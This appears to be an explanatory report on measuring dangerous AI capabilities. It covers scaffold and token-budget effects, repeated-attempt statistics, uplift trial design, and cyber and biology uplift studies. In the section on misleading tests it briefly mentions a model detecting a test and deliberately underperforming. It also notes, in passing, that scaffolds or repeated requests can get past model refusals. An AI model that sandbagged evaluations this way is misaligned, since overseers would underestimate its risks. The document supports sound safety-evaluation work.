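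*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an attacker could improve a model and its scaffold on a fixed budget. The imaginary attacker had a freely downloadable model, eight hours on one high-end AI chip and no outside help. The attacker could make repeated attempts, allow more steps per attempt, have the model rewrite its own prompts or its scaffold's workflow, or fine-tune it on its own successful solutions. Within that budget, which almost anyone could afford, performance on a set of hacking puzzles rose by more than 40% relative to the starting system. The test set had only 36 puzzles, taken from a competition for high-school students, so the figure is a poor guide to attacks on real networks. Still, a developer who had tested only the starting system would have missed the improvement.

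### Inference, systems and asset gains

Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and GovAI call such improvements "non-model gains" because they don't come from a better base model. They group these gains by source.

Inference gain comes from using more computing power while the model works on an answer. The small model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a technique for combining many candidate answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

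Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools, elaborate prompts and narrow fine-tuning. Google's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day vulnerability. Goemans and colleagues also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025. They accept that most products built on a model add nothing dangerous, but they worry about the exceptions because a scaffold is cheap compared with training and anyone can copy it once the method is known.

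Asset gain comes from something the developer doesn't have, such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws, records of non-public pathogens or specialised military hardware. A developer can't test for this gain without the asset, though few actors have such assets. Goemans and colleagues expect further gains from robot bodies, models that keep learning after release, and many AIs interacting.

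*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. It compared them by estimating how much extra training compute would produce the same improvement. If an enhanced model trained with compute C performs as well as a plain model trained with a larger amount C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each maths problem and submitted the one that a trained checker rated highest. It beat a model with 175 billion parameters, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train.

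Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. These are rough figures for models that are now old. They come from papers by other researchers, who may have chosen benchmarks that made their results look good. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate.

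That caution applies to the most striking number in the paper by Goemans and colleagues. To show how large asset gains might be, they cite Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute. The closest match in the 2023 review is an estimate of 1,700 times for a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned maths and science papers, which are not a restricted asset. The estimate also relies on an extrapolation that, according to the review itself, gave some implausibly high results. A direct comparison of two models supports only "more than 67" times. The gain from classified material is not publicly known.

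### The same model in different scaffolds

Experiments from 2026 gave different results on how much the scaffold matters. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. In one scaffold, the model simply alternated between thinking and acting. Another had the model write a plan before acting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

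With Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5 the gap was 6 points. The plain loop had a different browsing tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the difference. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but among Anthropic's three models, the strongest gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder tasks.

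By contrast, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a coding benchmark from October 2026, found little difference in accuracy between scaffolds. For the models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of six comparisons showed a significant difference, and it was 1.7 points. Token use varied much more. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found differences of up to 40-fold in tokens per solved task, while success rates differed by no more than 8 points. For an attacker with a fixed budget, halving the cost of each success is worth about as much as doubling the budget, so a scaffold can matter even when it doesn't change the score.

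A model can also get the same score with two scaffolds while solving different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. An attacker who fails with one scaffold may therefore succeed with the other. But small tests can exaggerate the effect of changing scaffolds. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 27 points, but this was a difference of four tasks out of 15, and a single trial had about 13 points of noise.

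*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends trying several scaffolds when evaluating a model, and treating the scaffold as part of what is being tested when evaluating a particular product. Attackers can choose their scaffold, so an assessor of misuse should try several that an attacker could plausibly obtain and report the best result.

### The same model with different budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) kept the scaffold fixed and varied the token budget for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, though the sample had only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge across many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens also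 added about 12 points. But nearly doubling an already large budget on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro added only 0.3 points, and scores on a medical benchmark also barely changed.

A low token cap reduces measured performance most on longer tasks. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens an agent needed for a cybersecurity or software task rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. AISI summarises a model's cybersecurity skill by its time horizon, which here is the human working time for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. The best models had an estimated time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

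On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of between 5 and 6 points per doubling. This model would fall below a 20% threshold at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, the measured rate is a lower bound.

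A system's score also depends on how it divides its tokens. McFadyen and colleagues split the token budget for one long run among ten short runs, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. The average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and the three newest models did worse with the split.

### Whether the base model still sets the limit

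One objection is that the base model still limits what any scaffold or budget can achieve. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many famous demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Newer evidence strengthens the objection. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the choice of model explained nine times as much of the variation in results as the choice of scaffold, although both shares were small.

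Goemans and colleagues reply that even if the best models still set the upper limit on capability, cheaper ways of improving weaker models let more people reach a dangerous level. They want to supplement model governance, for example with rules for systems, companies and cloud providers. The objection and the reply are compatible, because the base model may largely determine the worst that anyone can do, while the scaffold and the budget affect how many people can do it and at what price. A threshold about novices or small groups depends heavily on that access and price, so a company can't settle whether the threshold has been crossed by pointing to the limits of the base model.

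### What fifty attempts do to a 5% success rate

An attacker often needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At a 5% success rate, fifty attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success, because the probability that all fifty fail is 0.95^50, or about 0.08. At $10 a run, fifty attempts cost $500.

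A short test can easily miss a model's ability to do a task if the model succeeds only 5% of the time. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of seeing no success, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that zero observed successes do not imply a zero probability. A pass mark can also hide the ability. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. That threshold was meant to be cautious, but a task with a 5% success rate would still not count as passed.

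Testers don't know p and have to estimate the result from their runs. If c of n runs succeed, the usual estimate for k attempts, given in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) among others, is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With 2 successes in 10 runs, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no success, so the estimate for three attempts is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the observed 20% straight into the first formula gives 49%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

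Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. This often fails when the 5% is an average over different tasks. If a model always solves 5 tasks in 100 and never solves the other 95, fifty attempts at each task still solve only 5%. Most models fall between this case and an equal chance on every task. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), one agent solved 11 of 29 game-development tasks (38%) at the first attempt. Independent attempts at that rate would have solved about 76% within three tries, but the agent reached 62%. Testers should therefore apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results. The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. On *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of repairing security flaws, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trailed GPT-6 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts but led by 0.8 points when each had four.

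Attempts also stop being independent when the target reacts. Wei and colleagues contrast a file on the attacker's own computer, which an agent can attack repeatedly from the same starting point, with a login page that locks the account after several failures. The second attempt on an alert ticket seller may be harder than the first, and the fiftieth may be impossible. An attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can try fifty ticket sellers once each, which makes the simple formula more accurate.

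The other assumption is that the attacker can recognise a success. In cybersecurity this is often easy, because the attacker can see whether they got into the account. Someone with fifty AI-written laboratory protocols, of which two or three would work, may be unable to tell which they are. Picking one at random brings the chance of success back to 5%. An imperfect check helps only partly. Suppose an adviser approves every good protocol but also 10% of the bad ones. On average, the adviser would approve all 2.5 good protocols and 4.75 of the 47.5 bad ones, so only about a third of the approved protocols would work.

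McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models gain from recognizing correct answers by telling them, in some runs, whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised scores by 25 points with that feedback and 9 points without it. Even the 9-point gain is a generous estimate, because a run counted as successful if any of its answers was correct, and neither the model nor a user had to pick out the correct one.

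Some tasks require success every time, which becomes less likely as the number of attempts grows. On the business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Kimi K3 succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 94% of tasks, but in all 20 on only 18%. The first figure is relevant to the risk from a thief who can retry unnoticed, and the second to the risk from a saboteur who can't make a single mistake.

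### How a system test can mislead

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Sometimes the cause is a simple malfunction. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes spent most of an attempt on an automated script and never printed the results. A generic scaffold can also suit a model badly. In *AgencyBench* (2026), the same model did 20.5% better with its maker's own software than with a generic scaffold, though on only ten scenarios. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* tells testers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and look for egregious failures before trusting a score. Allowing more tokens won't correct the score if a model detects the test and deliberately underperforms, which the EU code lists as a form of deception.

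The opposite mistake is to give the model help that no real attacker would have. A test may confirm each correct answer in a field where the attacker could not check, or use a scaffold that a company's best engineers spent months building. The score is still a useful warning, because someone may later publish a similar scaffold, but it does not show what a novice could do today. Testers can handle both problems by reporting two scores, one with the strongest elicitation they can manage and one with the named actor's resources. If only the first crosses the threshold, the company has grounds for what Davidson and colleagues call a safety buffer, which means adding protections before the measured ability reaches the dangerous level.

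Finally, people quote scores without the budget. AISI includes it. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when limited to 2.5 million tokens for each task, has an 80% success rate on cyber work that would occupy an expert for 16 minutes. AISI restricts that estimate to its own test set-up and to tasks like the ones it used. For the criminal group, a report might read: "With safeguards off, in the best of three public scaffolds, the model broke into the practice network in 5 of 100 separate runs. Each run had up to 50 million tokens and cost $10 on average, or $200 per success." A reader can then work out the odds for a group with $500 and see that the test did not cover a group that builds its own scaffold.

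## Designing a trial of people working with a model

A system test leaves out the person, so an assessor whose threshold is about people also needs an uplift trial. Most uplift trials are randomised controlled trials (RCTs), which assign the AI to participants at random. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies, and 15 of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed were RCTs.

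A trial for the ticket-seller threshold in the earlier example would give untrained attackers up to a week to attack a copy of the site, with invented customers and no real money. To meet the threshold, attackers using the model would have to outperform people with only a search engine by 10 percentage points.

### Recruits, baseline and random assignment

Researchers can't recruit criminals, so they recruit stand-ins, often students, whose motives differ from an attacker's. They can at least control how much the stand-ins know. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026), covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The researchers set a maximum level of relevant education for each field, to exclude people who might not need the AI, and a minimum for most fields, to exclude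 people who couldn't begin the task. Such filters make recruiting harder. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants.

A company's own employees are easier to recruit than outsiders. But McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that employees may have more technical skill than many attackers, and that people who know each other may help each other. Real attackers are also often highly motivated. A bonus for success brings participants closer to that level of motivation, but it also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat.

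Participants who are told not to use AI can easily cheat, because AI tools are free on any phone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research organisation Active Site, in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. The organisers supplied laptops, blocked AI tools on them and on the network, and let the comparison group read online forums but not post questions. Some of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed also suggested an amnesty at the end of a trial, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without a penalty.

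The main analysis should count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who cheat or quit, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends. These people may differ from the other participants, so removing them would undo the randomisation. The assessor can repeat the analysis without them as a check.

In a small trial, chance can also produce lopsided groups. If 20 of 60 recruits use AI every day, 14 of them could end up in the same group. Stratified randomisation prevents this by randomising frequent and occasional users separately.

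A trial needs fewer recruits if each person works both with and without the AI, because it compares people with themselves. Zhang, Knight and colleagues did this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), with ten people who answered many separate questions. This design wouldn't work for the ticket site, which has only one flaw to find. Gupta and colleagues had one group write a plan without the model on the first day and revise it with the model on the second. No group revised its plan without the model, so part of any improvement may have come from the extra day's work.

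### Access, safeguards, training and time

With a chatbot, people carry out every step themselves, which suits a threat statement about someone who asks for advice. An agent runs commands itself and is closer to what an attacker with current software would use. But the person may then contribute little beyond the goal, in which case the trial would measure much the same thing as a system test and cost more.

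Whether participants get a chatbot or an agent may decide the result. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND trial for AISI that gave hacking challenges to 157 people, half of whom had AI chatbots. Hardly anyone finished the harder challenges. In a later study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), an agent solved all the same challenges with minimal human oversight. The agent also used newer models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the type of access. The ticket threshold specifies a coding tool, so the people recruited to test it should get an agent.

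When a trial tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the safeguards should be off, as in a system test. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the AI users met refusals, and 40% of those who did needed three or more follow-up requests, so the trial measured the models and their safeguards together. Hong and colleagues used models without the usual safety filters. To inform the release decision, a company can add a group that uses the model with its safeguards on.

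Trial designers also have to choose whether to train participants to use the model. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might get little from AI now but succeed with it after six months of learning. An untrained group shows what novices can do today, and a trained group gives a better idea of what they could do with practice. Most of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed favoured training participants, or recruiting people who already knew the tools, for trials meant to find a model's maximum effect. If there is a training course, the groups with and without the model should both take it, because it might also teach something about the task. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training before random assignment.

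Time limits in these trials vary widely. Aguirre and colleagues allowed eight hours, Zhang and colleagues up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and Hong and colleagues 39 four-hour sessions. A short trial costs less and gives participants less opportunity to cheat, but it can't show what a persistent novice would learn. During a long trial, the AI itself may change. One interviewee noticed the same model refusing more requests after an update. Using a frozen version avoids this problem. Hong and colleagues instead added new models as companies released them, which is closer to an attacker's situation but means the result can't be attributed to any single model.

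### Outcomes, graders and registration

The assessor should choose one primary outcome in advance. For the ticket trial, it could be whether money left the test account within the week. This outcome is easy to check, but it doesn't distinguish someone who almost succeeded from someone who never started, so the assessor should also record intermediate steps.

Many dangerous tasks can't be checked this directly. Gupta and colleagues had experts grade written plans, which nobody could safely carry out. Paper exercises let participants choose among many routes to a goal, but many of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* found them "highly dubious" as proxies for a real threat. Laboratory work with harmless materials tests practical skill, but it costs more and usually covers a single route, so an AI that doesn't help on that route may still help on another.

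Participants know whether they have an AI, but a trial can keep this information from the graders. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants labelled their samples with secret codes, two couriers who had no part in the grading collected them, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before grading. Written plans are harder to disguise, because a grader may recognise AI prose.

Before the trial starts, the assessor should pre-register it by filing a public, dated record of the outcomes and planned analysis. Otherwise, the assessor may be tempted to measure many outcomes and report only the one that shows an effect. If the AI makes no difference and the trial tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

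Gupta and colleagues fixed a decision rule beforehand. A gain had to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and it had to be at least 10% of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised them. The size requirement is sensible, since a large trial can detect gains too small to matter. But because the rule requires both kinds of gain, it could clear a model that helps people write a dangerous plan from scratch but not improve an existing one.

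### Calculating uplift and synergy

P(human) is the success rate of people working without the AI, P(team) is the rate of people working with it, and P(model) is the rate of the AI working alone. In practice, P(model) is the rate for a system with tools.

Uplift as a difference = P(team) − P(human)

Uplift as a ratio = P(team) / P(human)

Synergy = P(team) − max(P(human), P(model))

"Max" means the larger of the two rates, so synergy is positive only if the team beats both the person and the AI.

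Suppose people alone succeed 10% of the time, teams 30% and the AI alone 50%. Uplift is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points, or a ratio of 3, and synergy is 30 − 50 = −20 points.

If the success rate rises from 10% to 30%, the difference of 20 percentage points means that if 100 such people tried, about 20 more would succeed. The ratio means that each is three times as likely to succeed as before. An assessor should report both, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is also a tripling but adds only two successes per thousand attempts.

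Negative synergy means that the people made the AI perform worse, perhaps by overruling good suggestions. This result is not reassuring about misuse, because an attacker could raise the chance of success from the team's 30% to 50% just by letting the AI work alone. A company that planned its safeguards around the 30% figure would underestimate the danger.

### Why the system needs its own group

A trial with two groups of people measures uplift but not synergy, so it can't tell an assessor whether the team or the system is the more dangerous unit. That takes a third arm, in which the system attempts the same task without a person. These invented cases show what it adds:

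| People alone | Team | System alone | Uplift | Synergy | Unit to assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 50% | 20 points | −20 points | System |
| 10% | 30% | 5% | 20 points | 20 points | Human-model team |
| 10% | 12% | 50% | 2 points | −38 points | System |

A two-arm trial would give the same result for the top two rows. In the middle row, testing only the system would miss most of the danger, because the person supplies something the AI lacks. The bottom row is the most worrying for an assessor who relies only on trials with people, because the trial shows almost no uplift even though anyone who hands the AI the whole task succeeds half the time. Zhang and colleagues also measured the AI alone and found that it often outperformed the novices using it.

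The third arm, in which the AI works alone, needs no recruits, so it costs little for computer tasks. The system should get the same target, tools, time and scoring as the teams. Laboratory work is harder to arrange because most AI systems can't handle equipment or materials. An assessor could have a technician follow the AI's instructions exactly, or limit the comparison to planning.

### Earlier experiments on people and AI

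Experiments outside safety testing suggest that negative synergy is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On this scale, combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than whichever was better, the people or the AI (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

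Where people outperformed the AI, the combination scored 0.46 higher than people alone, but where the AI outperformed people, the combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone. One team found both patterns. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. At classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Novices in an uplift trial are more like the people judging hotel reviews, so an assessor should expect novices working with the AI to score lower than the AI alone wherever it can do the whole task itself.

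Those experiments mostly used older AI, and a person made the final decision in over 95% of the combinations. Tasks that involved creating something showed a gain of 0.19, which raised hopes for generative AI, but that figure came from only 34 results and could have been due to chance.

The same researchers have since built a review that AI agents keep up to date. It covers only generative AI, and by October 2026 it contained 1,955 results from 420 papers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report that combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better performer by 0.35, so generative AI has not removed the problem. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the work, but the review can't show that the division of labour was the cause. Workers from online task platforms also gained less than other participants, which is a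 reason not to recruit only from them.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results, or 9%, came with a measurement of the AI alone. The individual results also vary so much that an average can't predict what will happen with a particular threat.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose the true success rates in the ticket trial are 5% without the AI and 15% with it. The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. They also commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. With success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

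n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01 = 137 people per group. A slightly stricter version gives about 140, or 280 people in all.

Few trials are that large. The median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants, and a trial of that size would have about a 40% chance of detecting the rise from 5% to 15%. Detecting a smaller rise, from 5% to 10%, takes about 435 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a 0.5% significance level for new claims about AI, which would increase the number needed to detect the larger rise from 140 per group to roughly 235. Testing whether the AI helps one kind of user more than another takes about four times as many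 people as testing whether it helps at all.

Very hard tasks cause a floor effect, in which almost everyone fails with or without the AI. If the true success rates were 1% without the AI and 3% with it, the AI would triple the success rate, but detecting that would take about 770 people per group. After consulting experts and running pilots, Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. But only about 6% of all participants completed the core sequence of tasks, which left roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Tasks that nearly everyone can do without help cause the opposite problem, a ceiling effect.

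### What a null result leaves open

Suppose a company runs the ticket trial with 60 people per group, and 3 succeed without the AI and 9 with it. The measured uplift is 10 points, exactly the threshold, but the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +22 points. Because the interval includes zero, the company could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift", even though the same data are compatible with an uplift of twice the threshold.

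If 3 people succeed in each group, the measured uplift is zero, and the interval extends about 9 points either way. This is evidence against a 10-point gain, at least for these recruits, this model and this task. The ratio of the success rates is much less certain, because true rates of 2% and 8%, a fourfold increase, would also fit the data. A company that wants to show it is below a threshold should therefore report the upper end of the interval and check that it is below the threshold.

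*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot after which the researchers recommended "description over power", meaning that uplift studies should put a detailed account of how AI changes the way people work ahead of statistical power. They argue that uplift studies don't currently feed into go/no-go decisions. Description suits a pilot, and it can reveal whether recruits failed for a reason that an hour of training would fix. But the companies' thresholds do lead to go/no-go decisions about safeguards and release, and for those an assessor also needs a numerical estimate of uplift with an uncertainty interval.

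### Cost, delay and outdated models

Large trials are slow, though less expensive than one might expect. In a post on lessons from the Active Site trial, METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year, and METR describes finding skilled staff, especially to run operations, as a greater obstacle than money. Most of the costs are fixed, so letting the recruits use another model adds little to the total, but getting a separate result for each model would still require a separate group for each.

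The delay is harder to fix. Companies usually have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to the planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session on 22 August 2025. By then the models tested were no longer the best available, and people had had another half a year to gain experience with AI.

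METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using cheaper tests on each model in between. The trials would show how far to trust those tests. This works only for hosted models, because a company can tighten their safeguards after release. Trials with experts will be even harder, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and novel research has no agreed measure of success.

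Safeguards take months to build, so the post advises companies to develop them before a trial shows they are needed. It also recommends recording predictions before the trial. For the ticket trial, the company could ask security specialists what success rate they expect in each group and what result would make them change the safeguards. If they expect 1% and 3%, the company should find an easier task or many more recruits before it pays for the trial.

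## What trials in biology have found

In the Active Site trial, novices with AI completed a demanding laboratory workflow no more often than novices with only the internet. The organisers gave 77 people access to the leading models of mid-2025 and 76 people the internet alone. They set both groups five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus that can't multiply unaided. The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues report that four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), with P = 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, the AI group would still do at least this well about 76% of the time.

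The separate tasks look slightly better for AI, according to the figures Active Site published with the paper:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Core: keeping human cells alive and growing | 69% | 55% |
| Core: assembling pieces of DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing the harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Extension: measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

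The difference between the groups came close to statistical significance only in the cell-growing task (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 63% of the other group (P = 0.025), though excluding people by attendance partly undermines the random assignment. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

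Success rates don't measure partial progress, so Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people get started and get further, but did not clearly help them finish.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty and personal skill. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 20% of novices can do a task without AI, this estimate implies that 28% could do it with AI, with an interval from 15% to 52%.

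How reassuring this result is depends on how a threshold measures uplift. For the full core workflow, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, so these models would fall below a 10-point threshold like that in the ticket example. But on a task that 20% of novices can already do, the pooled estimate is consistent with a gain of more than 30 points. The trial gives good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about smaller tasks.

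Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish. The results fell short partly because the models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others but did not get them right any sooner. People who used the AI more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less confident that the AI was useful, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

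Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do each task separately. The trial therefore can't show whether a novice could set up a laboratory or complete a project from start to finish. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case, because better tools and more practised users could change it.

### Novices and models on computer tasks

Models of the same generation looked far more helpful in a study that Scale AI, a data company, ran with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, and 47 with scientific training and some programming experience did longer tasks, many involving code. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95%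 interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, where odds are successes divided by failures. The ratio of the two accuracies is nearer 3.5.

On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where the organisers had given both groups the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search, where AI might have helped most.

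The models often did better without the novices:

| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25% | 49% | −24 points |
| LAB-Bench (general biology research) | 42% | 61% | −18 points |
| Human pathogens | 41% | 41% (average of the models) | 0 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 21% | +7 points |

The table's score for AI alone is the best single model's, except on the pathogen test. Even the last row is doubtful evidence that people improved on what AI could do alone, because the full questions for Humanity's Last Exam were online and a few participants found them. Participants could also search the web and compare several models, while the models took the written tests in a single attempt with a plain prompt.

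Most novices (83%) tried to check the AI's answers, but those who deferred to it more tended to score higher. An assessor should therefore test the system alone first when a task ends in a written answer.

The Active Site trial had no group in which AI worked alone because its laboratory work needed human hands, though some laboratory work may not. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on computer tasks that combine biology and software, and leading models already match or exceed human experts on it. In the same study, an OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. This was one protocol on one machine, but it means a system can already be the right unit to assess for some physical steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a scaffold can also allow help that the model's own restrictions would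 prevent.

Novices gained much more in the Scale AI study than in the laboratory, but the two studies differed in people, tasks and scoring, so the gap does not show exactly how much the gain shrinks when novices move from computer tasks to laboratory work. Hong and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for part of the gap. Experts write most biology benchmarks and use technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

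### Smaller and older studies

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day procedure with bacteria. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least that large about one time in four. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the groups' second attempts harder to compare.

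The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw, including two problems that a written test would probably have missed. An earlier version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. People using o1 complained that its answers were too long and slowed them down.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported similar findings in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. Given tools such as search and code execution, models were increasingly able to design feasible laboratory protocols, and in some of the institute's tests their troubleshooting advice was better than that of people with PhDs. The evidence from laboratory work was thinner, and Hong and colleagues include the institute's work among the hands-on studies that were either very small or short.

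Studies from 2024 looked only at plans and written answers. RAND had teams plan a biological attack with or without a chatbot and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND's participants used models with safeguards on, while OpenAI gave its biologists a research version with fewer restrictions. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because today's models are far more capable.

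### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5

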